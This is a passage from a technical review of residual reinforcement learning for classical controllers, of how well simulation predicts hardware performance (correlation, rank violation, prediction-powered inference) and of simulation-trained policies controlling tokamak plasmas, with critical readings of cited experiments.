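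Both checks are harder on hazardous equipment, where operators may not allow fast or unusual test commands. They could instead restrict the policy to the range of motion they have measured, as the frequency ceiling did for the fish. This is sensible for a plant that is stable by itself, such as most cooling equipment, and the main drawback is some lost performance. It will not work for a fast unstable plant like the one in the delay example, because a slow controller cannot stabilize it.

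## Experiments on adding learning to a classical controller

In residual reinforcement learning, a residual policy learns what correction to add to each command of a classical controller:

u = π_c(s) + π_θ(s)

Here s is the measured state, π_c is the classical controller and π_θ is the residual policy, whose weights θ change during training. Designers often limit the size of the residual policy's correction. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (2019), π_c is a proportional controller that brings a robot's gripper to its goal from 5 centimetres away in about ten steps. The policy then only has to learn the fine movements that the proportional controller gets wrong.

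### Training the correction

During training, the learning algorithm treats the classical controller π_c as part of the plant. The policy issues a correction, the plant responds to the combined command, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters θ to raise the reward. Because π_c does not depend on θ, the algorithm does not need to differentiate it. *Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018) points out that the method therefore works with any existing controller.

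The researchers set the last layer of the network to zero before training, so the correction was zero everywhere and the first run was exactly as good as the classical controller. They also trained the critic alone for a while before changing the policy, because an inaccurate critic would push the policy away from this good start. Performance still dropped early in training before it recovered, so starting with a zero correction does not guarantee that the combination will always do at least as well as the classical controller.

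The policy usually receives more information than the classical controller. It may also receive the classical command, which helps it determine the needed correction. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020) uses this arrangement with a human operator in place of the classical controller.

Exploration is safer than in learning from scratch because the random variations are added to a sensible command, so the plant stays near states that the classical controller would visit. Limiting the size of the correction keeps the plant even closer to those states. But this helps little on equipment where even a small deviation is dangerous.

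### The first experiments

In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) trained a real robot arm to insert a block between two standing blocks without tipping them over. The hand-designed controller used only the gripper's position. The learned policy also received the blocks' positions and angles and the vertical contact force.

When the standing blocks were aligned, the hand-designed controller succeeded in all 20 attempts, both alone and combined with the learned policy. When the team turned the blocks randomly by up to 20 degrees, the controller succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts alone and 15 of 20 with the policy. The policy had learned to nudge the blocks into line, which would be hard to program by hand. Learning helped only when conditions differed from those the controller was designed for, and a fixture that held the blocks straight would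 also have solved the problem.

Training took about 8,000 steps, or three hours on the robot. A policy without the classical controller learned more slowly and moved through a wider range of positions, which increases the risk of damage. In a simpler version of the task with the standing blocks fixed in place, residual learning that started from a policy trained in simulation needed fewer than 1,000 steps on the robot.

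Silver and colleagues worked entirely in simulation, with controllers that each had a known flaw. Their success rates for five of the six tasks were roughly as follows:

| Task | Flaw in the classical controller | Classical alone | With correction | Learning from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | Coarse planning | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a slippery block | Tuned for over five times the friction | 45% | 100% | 100% |
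| Pick up and place a block | Gains set too high | 50% | 100% | 100%, with ten times the data |
| Drag a block with a hook | No allowance for sensor noise | 15% | 80% | Near 0% |
| Drag varied objects over bumps | Designed for a cube on a flat table | 55% | Just under 80% | No better than chance |

The hook results are the most impressive, since neither the classical controller nor learning from scratch could do those tasks reliably. The pick-and-place result is weaker evidence for the value of learning, because the team had deliberately raised the gains until the arm oscillated, and an engineer would fix that by lowering them.

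The team also tested whether the classical controller helps only by guiding exploration. During training, the program sometimes executed the classical controller's command, but the final policy had to work without it. This policy generally did better than one learned from scratch but worse than the residual policy, and on the noisy hook task it had barely begun to succeed after 5 million steps. Keeping the classical controller in the final command therefore helps beyond guiding exploration.

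### A vehicle powertrain with backlash

In a car, a sudden change in motor torque twists the shafts and makes the body vibrate. Backlash, the small gap between gear teeth, makes the vibration worse because when the torque reverses, the gears cross the gap freely and then collide. In *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026) added a residual policy to a classical vibration controller and tested the combination on a physical rig.

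The classical controller is an H₂ controller, which minimizes the average squared error that random disturbances cause in a linear model, in this case one without backlash. It belongs to the same family as the LQG controllers in Doyle's counterexample. The residual policy is a network with two hidden layers of 64 units each, small enough for an embedded processor. Its inputs are the target motion, the measured motion, the error with its integral and derivative, and the H₂ command.

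The team trained the policy in simulation for 500 four-second runs, about 33 minutes of simulated operation. In each run, they randomly varied two masses, three damping coefficients and the width of the gap by up to 50 per cent either way. They trained five such policies from different random starting points, and five more that produced the whole command without the H₂ controller.

On the rig, a linear motor drives three masses connected in a row, with an adjustable gap between leaf springs on either side of the middle mass. The processor issued a command every 6 milliseconds, and the policies ran without further training. In the results below, lower numbers mean a smaller tracking error over the run, and the numbers for learned policies are averages over all five.

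| Test | H₂ alone | H₂ with correction | Learned policy alone | No control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, nominal linear model | 0.589 | 0.796 | 0.979 | 2.694 |
| Simulation, 100 random plants | 0.646 | 0.700 | 0.950 | 2.033 |
| Simulation, 256 extreme combinations | 1.670 | 1.091 | 1.478 | 3.600 |
| Rig, 5 mm gap | 0.263 | 0.234 | 0.400 | 0.739 |
| Rig, 7.5 mm gap | 0.369 | 0.361 | 0.546 | 1.119 |

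The H₂ controller alone was best on the nominal model, as expected, and also had the lowest average error over the random plants. But its error varied more across those plants, with a standard deviation of 0.50 compared to 0.31 with the correction, and it did much worse than the combination at the extremes of the parameter ranges. An operator with one well-measured plant might prefer the H₂ controller alone, while a manufacturer of thousands of cars that wear differently might prefer the combination.

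On the rig, the correction reduced the error by 11 per cent with the nominal gap and by 2 per cent with the wider one. The five policies gave nearly identical results, but the paper reports only one figure per case for the H₂ controller and does not report how much it varies between runs. The 2 per cent difference may therefore be run-to-run variation. The two cases also used different target motions, so the smaller gain cannot be attributed to the wider gap.

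In the recorded commands, the H₂ controller supplied most of the command throughout. Just after a sudden change of target, when the gap briefly opened, the policy's correction opposed the H₂ command, which appears to have helped by slowing the motor and softening the collision. The rig still overshot more than the simulation had predicted. Yonezawa and colleagues suspect motor friction and nonlinear springs, which the simulator did not include.

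### What a limit on the correction guarantees

Suppose a classical controller brings a deviation x back towards zero at a rate of 5 per second, while a constant disturbance pushes with a strength of 1. With a learned correction r, the loop is

x′ = −5x + 1 + r

The deviation settles where x′ = 0, at x = (1 + r)/5, which is 0.2 without a correction. If the designer limits r to 0.5 in either direction, the best correction reduces the deviation to 0.1 and the worst raises it to 0.3. Even a correction that varies randomly can do no more lasting harm than this, because the effect of each push decays at a rate of 5 per second. The limit also caps the benefit, since removing the deviation entirely would take r = −1, and a limit that allowed this would also allow a deviation of 0.4.

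Yonezawa and colleagues prove a version of this for any linear classical controller that stabilizes the nominal model. In simplified form, the deviation eventually stays below

K₁w̄ + K₂ū + K₃Δ̄

where w̄ is the largest disturbance or target signal, ū is the limit on the correction and Δ̄ is the largest error in the model's equations of motion. The constants K₁, K₂ and K₃ come from the nominal loop. The policy's weights do not appear at all, so the bound holds however badly the policy has been trained. They conclude that the learned policy cannot destabilize the loop.

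That conclusion depends on Δ̄ being finite. For backlash it is, because the force missing from the model cannot exceed the stiffness of the shaft times the width of the gap. But an error in a mass or a damping coefficient produces a mismatch that grows with the motion. Suppose that the classical loop in the example is really unstable:

x′ = 2x + 1 + r

The model error relative to the assumed −5x is 7x, which has no fixed bound unless x is already bounded. Starting from zero, x grows even with the best allowed correction, r = −0.5, and passes 100 within three seconds. Yonezawa and colleagues argue that the mismatch is bounded within the operating region, but that assumes the plant stays in that region, which a stability proof has to establish. They do not calculate the bound for their rig, and their proof treats control as continuous although the processor updates its command only every 6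 milliseconds.

A small correction can also excite motion that is missing from the model. For example, a steady force of 0.5 might move a machine part by 0.01 millimetres. If the part vibrates with a damping ratio of only 1 per cent, the same force alternating at the resonant frequency would move it by 0.5 millimetres, 50 times as far. A policy that reacts slightly late to the vibration can supply force at that frequency, much as the stiff Franka arm oscillated in the experiments on controller gains. In a nonlinear plant, a brief push may move the state so far that the classical controller cannot recover.

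Input-to-state stability extends the argument to nonlinear plants. A loop has this property if its deviation always satisfies

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest disturbance so far)

where β fades to zero with time and γ grows from zero with the size of the disturbance. In the example, β is |x(0)|e^(−5t) and γ is the disturbance divided by 5. A learned correction counts as one more disturbance, so a designer who knows γ can work out how large a correction the loop can absorb.

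*Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) adds a learned residual policy to a classical controller for a six-jointed arm. The classical controller combines model predictive control with a disturbance observer, which estimates unexpected torques so that the controller can cancel them. The observer misses most torques that vary faster than about 1.8 times a second, and the residual policy is meant to cancel what remains.

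Their limit on the correction depends on e, the combined size of the errors in joint angle and speed. At each step the controller lowers a measure of cost by at least 9.65e², and a disturbance raises it by at most 2.02 times its size. Setting aside enough of this margin for the torques that the observer misses gives

largest correction = 4.78 (e² − 0.05²)

with no correction at all when e is below 0.05. At a typical error of 0.1, this allows 0.04 newton-metres, while the torques to be cancelled are on the order of one newton-metre. The rule was safe but useless. The team therefore multiplied the limit by 3.5 and added a ceiling of 3 newton-metres. By their own formula, this widens the guaranteed error from 0.05 to about 0.79.

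Even the wider guarantee assumes that the classical loop is stable in the region where the arm works, and it allows only about 0.012 newton-metres for the torques that the observer misses. The constants 9.65 and 2.02 are the 10th and 90th percentiles of simulated measurements, so some states will be less favourable than the proof assumes.

In simulation, the team replaced the policy with one that always pushed in the same direction as the disturbance. The error grew far beyond that of the classical controller without the limit, but stayed within the theoretical bound when the limit was applied. This is a useful test for any residual policy because it checks the limit independently of the training.

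On the real arm, with an added 500-gram weight and oscillating torques, the trained policy reduced the average tracking error from 25.7 to 18.5 millimetres on a circle and from 27.8 to 23.1 on a figure of eight, over ten trials each. It also reduced the path error from 16.1 to 10.0 millimetres when a machine shook the arm's base. The policy had never trained on a shaking base, but the shaking frequency, 2.5 cycles a second, was at the upper end of the range of torque frequencies it had trained on. The classical controller may not have been the best available, since a faster observer might have provided some of the same benefit, though with more sensor noise.

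### Continued training on the plant

The powertrain and arm policies stopped learning before they reached the hardware, but other teams continued training on the hardware itself. *SPARR* (2026) starts with a simulation-trained assembly policy and learns a correction to it on the real robot, using recorded successes to speed up learning. In *Res-HIL* (2026), a person steps in where the base policy fails, and the residual policy learns from these interventions.

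Many teams adjust the simulation-trained policy itself, which is called fine-tuning, but the policy may then lose what it learned in simulation. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a model race car. The problem starts with the critic, whose estimates of future reward come from the simulator and are wrong on the real robot. If the critic overrates an action, the policy shifts towards that action and reaches states where the critic's estimates are even worse.

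The remedy is to reduce the critic's error before changing the policy. If each update removes a tenth of the error, 90 per cent remains after one update and 12 per cent after 20. The team therefore updated the policy only once for every 20 critic updates, and in smaller steps. When both were updated at the same rate, as is usual, training failed to improve the policy on any of the three robots. Learning was also faster and more stable when training began with half old simulated data and half real data, then moved to real data alone.

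The arm had learned in simulation to find a cube by camera, but on the real robot it often failed to grasp the cube. About ten minutes of training on the real robot, including resets, brought its success rate close to perfect. People still reset the robots and monitored their safety. The four-legged robot needed fine-tuning partly because the team had restricted the speeds it practised in simulation. With a policy trained on the full range of speeds, it walked well without any real-world training.

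In one set of runs, the team collected 5,000 steps of data before changing the policy on the arm. A cooling plant that receives one command every five minutes would need about 17 days to collect that many steps.

Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *SLowRL*, protected a four-legged robot during fine-tuning in two ways. A safety filter handed control to a separate recovery policy whenever the body tilted too far. They also froze the original weights W₀ of each layer and trained only a small addition, W = W₀ + BA, where B is a single column and A a single row. This cuts the number of trainable weights by about 99 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning of a deliberately fragile trotting policy caused an average of 14.25 falls or other failures per training run. The filter alone reduced this to 7.5, and using both methods reduced it to zero. The corresponding figures for jumping are 69, 17.5 and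 2 in the paper's table, but its text gives different values for some of them.

Freezing the original weights is also useful for hazardous equipment because an operator can remove the addition and recover the exact policy that was tested. The same is true of a residual policy and of the method in *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), which freezes a humanoid's control network and adjusts only a short list of numbers that describes its surroundings. Ordinary fine-tuning can be undone only if someone has kept a copy of the old weights.

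Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, recorded about 30 minutes of a two-legged robot walking under 20 different policies. They used the data to adapt a neural network that predicts the robot's motion, then retrained the policy entirely inside that network instead of on the robot. The variety of policies mattered because, in a simulated test, a network trained on data from a single policy predicted that another policy would walk steadily when it in fact fell at once.

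On the real robot, the original policy failed every trial with a 15-kilogram load (about 80 per cent of the robot's weight) and every trial on an oiled surface. The retrained policies succeeded in 4 of 5 trials with the load and 5 of 5 on oil. With so few trials, the true success rates could be as low as 28 per cent with the load and 48 per cent on oil. The robot probably also fell while the data was being recorded, since the original policy failed in these conditions.

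In simulated tests with a load, a simpler method that fitted the load's mass and retrained the policy in an ordinary simulator succeeded 96 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for the adapted network. In the other condition, a slippery floor, the same method estimated a friction coefficient of 0.89 when the true value was 0.25, and the resulting policy failed every time.

Dai and colleagues retrained a separate policy for each condition but do not report how either policy walks on a dry floor without a load. An operator who adapts a policy to a worn pump would need to test that policy on a pump in good condition before fitting a new pump.

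## Paired tests that compare simulated with physical performance

A simulated score helps an engineer choose or approve a controller only if it predicts performance on hardware. Researchers test this by running the same policies on the same tasks in simulation and on hardware, matching the starting conditions as closely as they can, and comparing the results. A simulator may predict how often a policy succeeds, which of several policies is best, or when each one fails. It can predict one of these well and the others poorly. Nearly all of this work is on robot arms and small mobile robots, where hundreds of failures are inexpensive.

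### Correlation and rank violation

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, introduced the sim-to-real correlation coefficient (SRCC), which is the ordinary Pearson correlation calculated across policies. If policy i scores sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ on hardware, and s̄ and r̄ are the average scores, then

SRCC = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √( Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² )

The Pearson correlation between the simulated scores sᵢ and the physical scores rᵢ equals 1 when the points (sᵢ, rᵢ) lie on a rising straight line and is near 0 when the scores have no linear relation.

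Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out that the correlation between simulated and physical success rates depends heavily on how much the policies differ. Suppose a simulator gives every policy's true success rate exactly, and each policy gets 50 physical trials, so its measured rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The correlation will be about 0.97 if the true rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, but only about 0.58 if they have a standard deviation of 5 points, even though the simulator is just as accurate. Adding a few policies that almost always fail is therefore an easy way to raise the correlation.

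Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the scores, so it ignores whether two misranked policies were nearly equal or far apart. Li and colleagues proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) to take the size of the mistake into account:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ| · [simulator puts i and j in the wrong order]

The bracket is 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Each policy contributes its worst misranking, measured by the difference in hardware performance, and the result is the average of these values over all n policies.

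If four policies score 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent in simulation and 50, 40, 30 and 20 per cent on hardware, the correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0, yet every prediction is 40 percentage points too high. The simulator still identifies the best policy, but an operator who requires a success rate of 80 per cent would approve two policies that achieve only 50 and 40 per cent on hardware. Swapping the simulated scores of the two middle policies would raise the MMRV to 0.05, and swapping those of the best and worst instead would raise it to 0.25.

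### A navigation simulator with slippery walls

Kadian and colleagues trained nine policies to steer a small wheeled robot to a given point. They scanned a laboratory room with three arrangements of cardboard obstacles and loaded the scans into Habitat, the simulator in which the policies had trained. Each policy attempted five routes per arrangement three times each, in simulation and on the robot. The 405 physical runs took about 40 hours.

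With the settings of a 2019 competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their success on the robot varied widely. The correlation was 0.603 for a score that also rewards short paths. Much of the mismatch came from how the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, and the policies had learned to use this sliding to take shortcuts, but the real robot stops when its bumper touches something.

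The team then tried 22 settings, combining sliding on or off with 11 levels of random motor error. The best setting, with no sliding and no motor error, raised the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the path score, and reduced misordered pairs from 9 to 5 out of 36.

Turning off the sliding corrected a genuine fault. But the team used the same nine policies to choose the settings and to calculate the correlation of 0.844, so the correlation would probably be lower for new policies. Even without that problem, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.41 to 0.97 because the sample is only nine policies.

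The team also ran the policies in simulated scans of other buildings. The path scores from those runs, listed in the paper's table, correlate with the robot's laboratory scores at 0.74 under the competition settings but at only 0.24 under the tuned ones. The robot never drove in those buildings, and the policies' true ranking there may be different, but these results give no reason to think that tuning Habitat for one room made it a better predictor in general.

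Simulated scores predict real performance much better when the simulated task closely matches the real one. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared networks that process a robot's camera images. Scores on a general simulated benchmark had a correlation of −0.475 with real performance, so networks that scored higher in simulation tended to do worse on robots. In simulations that copied the real set-up, the correlation was 0.895.

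### SIMPLER and a later retest

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a simulator for testing policies trained on recordings of real robots. They fitted the simulated arm's control gains to recorded motions and put photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects. Across six policies on three tasks, simulated and real success rates had an average correlation of 0.924 and an average mean maximum rank violation (MMRV, where lower is better) of 0.056. Ranking the policies by their errors on held-out recordings, a common shortcut, gave a correlation of 0.308 and an MMRV of 0.375.

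Two of the six policies were early versions of another policy in the test, saved before its training had finished. Including them widened the range of performance, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. The team produced more convincing evidence by making a prediction in simulation before testing it on the real robot. In simulation, one policy's success rate depended strongly on the colour of the robot arm, rising from 0 to 29 per cent with a better-matched colour, while another policy was less sensitive. The team then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and the same policy was again more sensitive.

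*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) retested SIMPLER alongside two newer simulators. Five policies attempted nine tasks on a real arm, with changes to the scene's appearance, the layout, the object or the wording of the instruction. The study used 1,115 physical and 11,800 simulated trials. SIMPLER covered only some of the tasks and had no test with unfamiliar objects.

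| Simulator | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.700 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.575 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.400 | 0.128 |

The policies and tasks differed from those in the original study, so SIMPLER's low score does not refute the earlier one, but it does show that a high correlation on one set-up may not hold on another. The averages also hide large differences. VLA-Arena's ranking of the five policies matched the physical ranking exactly when the instructions changed, but the rank correlation was zero when the scene's appearance changed.

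The retest also compared what made the policies fail. On the real arm, unfamiliar objects reduced performance most, followed by layout changes. REALM reproduced this order, but in VLA-Arena layout changes reduced performance most. Training the policies a little more in REALM improved its predictions, and 10 demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the policies' weaknesses in simulation matched their real ones less closely than with no extra training, probably because the policies had overfitted to the simulator.

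### Good rankings and wrong levels

In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) tested five policies on a low-cost arm that had to put household objects in a bin or place them relative to other objects. Four were neural networks trained only on simulated demonstrations. The fifth was a language model that wrote code to move the arm and called one of those networks, Galaxea 0.5, to grasp objects. Each policy attempted the same 45 layouts in simulation and on the arm, for 225 physical trials in all.

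| Policy | Successes in simulation | Successes on the arm | Simulation too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 of 45 | 29 of 45 | 20 points |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 of 45 | 24 of 45 | 13 points |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 of 45 | 11 of 45 | 31 points |
| π0.5 | 22 of 45 | 8 of 45 | 31 points |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 of 45 | 7 of 45 | 9 points |

The policies ranked in the same order in simulation as on the physical arm, so the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) was 0, with a 95 per cent interval reaching 0.169. The correlation between simulated and physical performance was 0.90. The exact match in ranking was partly luck, since π0.5 beat MolmoAct2 on the arm by a single trial.

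The error in these simulated success rates ranged from 9 to 31 points, so subtracting a constant could not have corrected them. Part of the error came from the bin, which was much lighter in reality than in simulation, so the real arm often knocked it out of place. In 57 trials a policy succeeded in simulation but failed on the real arm, and in 10 it did the reverse.

Simulated success rates are not always an upper bound on real ones, though Hickok's recommendation to treat them that way may be reasonable for this simulator. *DREAM* (2026) tested three policies on two tasks, and simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points lower than real success in all but one case. *X2Real* (2026) describes a policy that put glasses on a shelf in 70 per cent of real attempts but never in simulation. In that paper, the correlation between simulated and real performance was 0.96 on general manipulation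 tasks but 0.74 when the other tasks were included.

DREAM's correlations were 0.98 and 0.99, but these are weak evidence because they come from only three policies. Three pairs of unrelated scores would give a correlation of at least 0.98 about 6 per cent of the time. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 for four policies on three tasks, each at several levels of difficulty.

Other teams compared their simulators with RoboArena, a shared programme of physical robot tests. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 with 752 RoboArena trials on picking up objects, and less certain results for opening and closing things, which had fewer trials. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the physics simulator with a neural network that generates video. Its scores for eight policies had a correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena's.

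### Correcting many simulated trials with a few physical ones

Paired trials can also measure a simulator's error in level and remove it. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and statisticians use it wherever good measurements are scarce and rough predictions are cheap. Let Y be the score of a physical trial and F the score of its simulated twin. A team runs n paired trials and N further simulated ones, and estimates the policy's physical success rate as

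average Y in the pairs + (average F in the further trials − average F in the pairs)

Suppose 50 paired trials average 0.70 on hardware and 0.80 in simulation, and a large simulated sample averages 0.78. The simulator overestimates performance by 0.10 on the paired trials, so the corrected estimate is 0.78 − 0.10 = 0.68. This is below the hardware average of 0.70 because the paired trials happened to be slightly easier than average.

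This estimate is right on average however biased the simulator is, provided the team chooses the paired trials at random from the same conditions as the simulated ones. Its precision depends on how well the simulator predicts individual trials. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) splits the variance into two parts:

variance = σ²(Y − F)/n + σ²(F)/N

Here σ²(F) is the variance of the simulated scores and σ²(Y − F) that of the differences within pairs. More simulation shrinks only the part with N. Physical trials alone have a variance of σ²(Y)/n, so with unlimited simulation the method saves physical trials only if

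σ²(Y − F) < σ²(Y)

When Y and F have equal variance, their correlation across trials must exceed 0.5. The SRCC instead measures correlation across policies, so a simulator can rank policies well and still be poor at predicting which trials will fail.

The example shows how much this matters. The averages of 0.70 and 0.80 mean 35 physical and 40 simulated successes in 50 pairs, but they leave open which trials succeeded. Suppose there are 5,000 further simulated trials:

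| Outcome of the 50 pairs | Simulator predicts trials well | Simulator's outcomes are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Success in both | 34 | 28 |
| Success on hardware only | 1 | 7 |
| Success in simulation only | 6 | 12 |
| Failure in both | 9 | 3 |
| Standard error of the corrected estimate | 5.1 points | 8.6 points |
| Physical trials alone with the same precision | 80 | 28 |

The corrected estimate is 0.68 in both cases. The 50 physical trials alone would have a standard error of 6.5 points. Compared with using those trials alone, a good simulator adds as much precision as 30 more physical trials would, while an uninformative one reduces precision as much as losing 22 would. The simulator neither improves nor reduces precision when 11 of the 50 pairs disagree.

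In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items, with 60 paired trials at a time. It saved just over 25 per cent of the physical trials for a policy whose real and simulated scores had a correlation of about 0.7, and just over 20 per cent for another with a correlation of 0.59. These savings were smaller than the variances alone would suggest because the team used wider confidence intervals that remain valid for small samples.

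When the team left out the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to −0.05 and simulation saved no physical trials. The differences between real and simulated scores had a variance of 0.029, compared with 0.014 for the real scores alone. The policy's average score without that position was 0.983, so there were hardly any failures to predict. This is discouraging for hazardous equipment, where an acceptable controller should almost never fail.

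*Sim2Val* (2025) reports a much larger reduction in the real scenes needed to test automated driving. Its simulator reconstructs recorded road scenes, so real and simulated results agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.995. At that correlation, 138 paired scenes gave the same precision as 807 real scenes alone.

*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) protects against poor simulators by multiplying the correction by a weight λ, which is estimated from the paired data. At λ = 0 the method ignores the simulator. With many paired trials, the method is never worse than using physical trials alone, but the estimate of λ is unreliable when there are few. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that for normally distributed scores the weighted method helps only if the correlation between simulated and physical scores exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of pairs. This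 threshold is 0.14 for 50 pairs and 0.35 for 10. The paper also found that using the same pairs to choose λ and to calculate the error tends to make confidence intervals too narrow.

### Rare failures, new conditions and optimized policies

A high correlation between simulated and physical performance across policies mostly reflects common failures. Policies that succeed 40 and 70 per cent of the time are easy to tell apart, but a failure that happens once in a thousand runs will rarely appear in a paired test.

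Prediction-powered inference can give false confidence here. Suppose again that a pump never fails in simulation, but that the real one now fails in one run out of 200. There is a 78 per cent chance that 50 paired runs will all succeed in both places. Every difference is then zero, so the estimated success rate is 100 per cent and the simple variance formula gives no uncertainty. The small-sample intervals that Badithela and colleagues use avoid this mistake, but they cannot supply the missing information about failures, and very rare failures need other kinds of evidence.

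As with new set-ups, the correction may not hold under new conditions, because it removes the average error over the conditions in the paired trials, and that error may be quite different elsewhere. Badithela and colleagues took most of their simulated objects from a public library because they owned only about 120 real ones. They removed objects unlike their own, but their result still depends on the two collections being similar. For a cooling plant, paired trials in mild weather would be little use for estimating the simulator's error in a heatwave.

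The agreement may also disappear once a team starts to optimize against the simulator. In many of these tests, the policies had learned from real recordings, so they could not exploit the simulator's faults. Hickok's networks trained in simulation, but they learned by copying human demonstrations, which does little to steer them toward such faults. Kadian and colleagues trained each of their policies by reinforcement learning for 500 million steps, and those policies did learn to exploit a fault. If a team measures a correlation of 0.9 and then uses the same simulator to search for the highest-scoring policy, simulation optimization bias affects that policy's score, so the team needs to run new paired trials of it.

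*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) recommends that anyone reporting simulated results state whether paired physical trials exist and how many there were. For a controller trained in the simulator, it is just as important to know whether those trials came before or after the last round of training.

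## Trials on fusion plasmas

A tokamak plasma is unstable and can hit the wall within milliseconds, so it is a harder test of a simulation-trained policy than most robots. Teams at three tokamaks have let such policies control real plasmas. The policies usually kept the plasma stable but often held it slightly off target in ways the simulator had not predicted.

### Coils, shape and vertical instability

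One set of coils produces a magnetic field that runs the long way around the vessel. The plasma carries a current of 100,000 amperes or more, whose field circles the plasma, and the two fields together confine it. A magnetic controller commands a second set of coils, the poloidal field coils, which drive this current and set the plasma's position and shape.

The plasma's boundary is the outermost magnetic surface that closes on itself. In a limited plasma, the boundary touches the wall. In a diverted plasma, the coils create an X-point, where the boundary crosses itself, and escaping particles follow the field from there to a part of the wall designed to handle the heat. No sensor measures the boundary directly, so conventional control systems calculate it from magnetic measurements, a process called equilibrium reconstruction.

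Stretching the plasma vertically improves confinement but makes its position unstable. If it drifts up or down, the field pushes it further in that direction, and the displacement grows exponentially. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, warn that the resulting electromagnetic forces can threaten the machine's structure. Loss of vertical control is one cause of disruptions, in which the plasma is lost abruptly. On EXL-50U, 95 of 251 recent discharges (single plasma experiments) ended in disruptions, and vertical displacement accounted for 77 per cent of these.

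A machine that disrupts this often and keeps running can evidently survive most failed tests. But even a few disruptions could irreversibly damage the plasma-facing parts of ITER, the much larger tokamak under construction in France, according to *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024).

### The TCV experiment

Degrave and colleagues trained their policies in a simulator called FGE. At each step, it finds the plasma current distribution for which magnetic forces balance the plasma's pressure, and it models the coils and vessel with circuit equations. It does not calculate how heat moves through the plasma. Between runs, the team varied three plasma properties within ranges taken from past experiments: the pressure, the concentration of current near the centre and the electrical resistance. On the machine, the policy had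 50 microseconds to turn each set of 92 measurements into coil voltages.

The team also penalized the policy for entering regions that the simulator represented badly, which they call learned-region avoidance. For example, a real power supply can stick at zero current when a coil's current changes direction and the requested voltage is too low, but the simulated supply included only a delay and voltage offsets. The team penalized currents near zero, and the policy learned to apply a higher voltage when reversing a current, which avoided the fault on the machine.

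This deals with a structural mismatch without modeling it, but the simulator must still be accurate enough outside the bad region to predict which commands lead into it.

The team tested policies for several plasma shapes. The table gives root-mean-square errors.

| Plasma | Shape error | Plasma current error |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration, several shapes in turn | 0.75 cm | 0.62 kA |
| Very tall plasma (elongation 1.9) | 1.6 cm | 1.2 kA |
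| Shape proposed for ITER, with beam heating | 1.4 cm | 2.6 kA |
| D-shape pointing inwards (negative triangularity) | 1.3 cm | 3.5 kA |
| "Snowflake" with two X-points close together | 0.65 cm | 0.50 kA |

For the first demonstration, the team considered 2 centimetres and 5 kiloamperes reasonable targets, and all five results meet them. The reconstruction used to measure the shape is accurate to only about a centimetre, so small differences between rows mean little.

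The tall plasma is the most impressive example of control. Its vertical instability grew at about 1,400 per second, so an uncorrected displacement would increase by 15 per cent in the 0.1 milliseconds between commands. In the simple delay example, proportional control of such a plant would fail with any delay of 0.7 milliseconds or more. A policy trained without realistic delays could easily have failed here, although the team did not test one on the machine. The policy also held the shape of the heated plasma as its pressure rose, even though the simulator did not model the heating.

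The published successes followed earlier failures. According to Tracey's slides for a 2023 talk on behalf of Degrave and colleagues, an early discharge lasted 0.024 seconds, and the team had to upgrade the simulator and revise the reward before a policy succeeded. The final policies transferred without further training, but the team had already used runs on the tokamak to help correct the simulator. Degrave and colleagues warn that their policies are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions, and they recommend a simpler fallback controller or an interlock for any tokamak that cannot tolerate disruptions.

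### Steady errors and better simulated scores

The 2022 policies held some quantities, such as the plasma's elongation, slightly off target. A PID controller removes such an offset with its integral term, which adds up past errors. A network needs memory to do the same, but a network with memory might also overfit to the simulator.

Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, instead calculated the average plasma-current error since the start of control and gave it to the policy as an extra input:

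average error at step t = (1/t) Σ eᵢ

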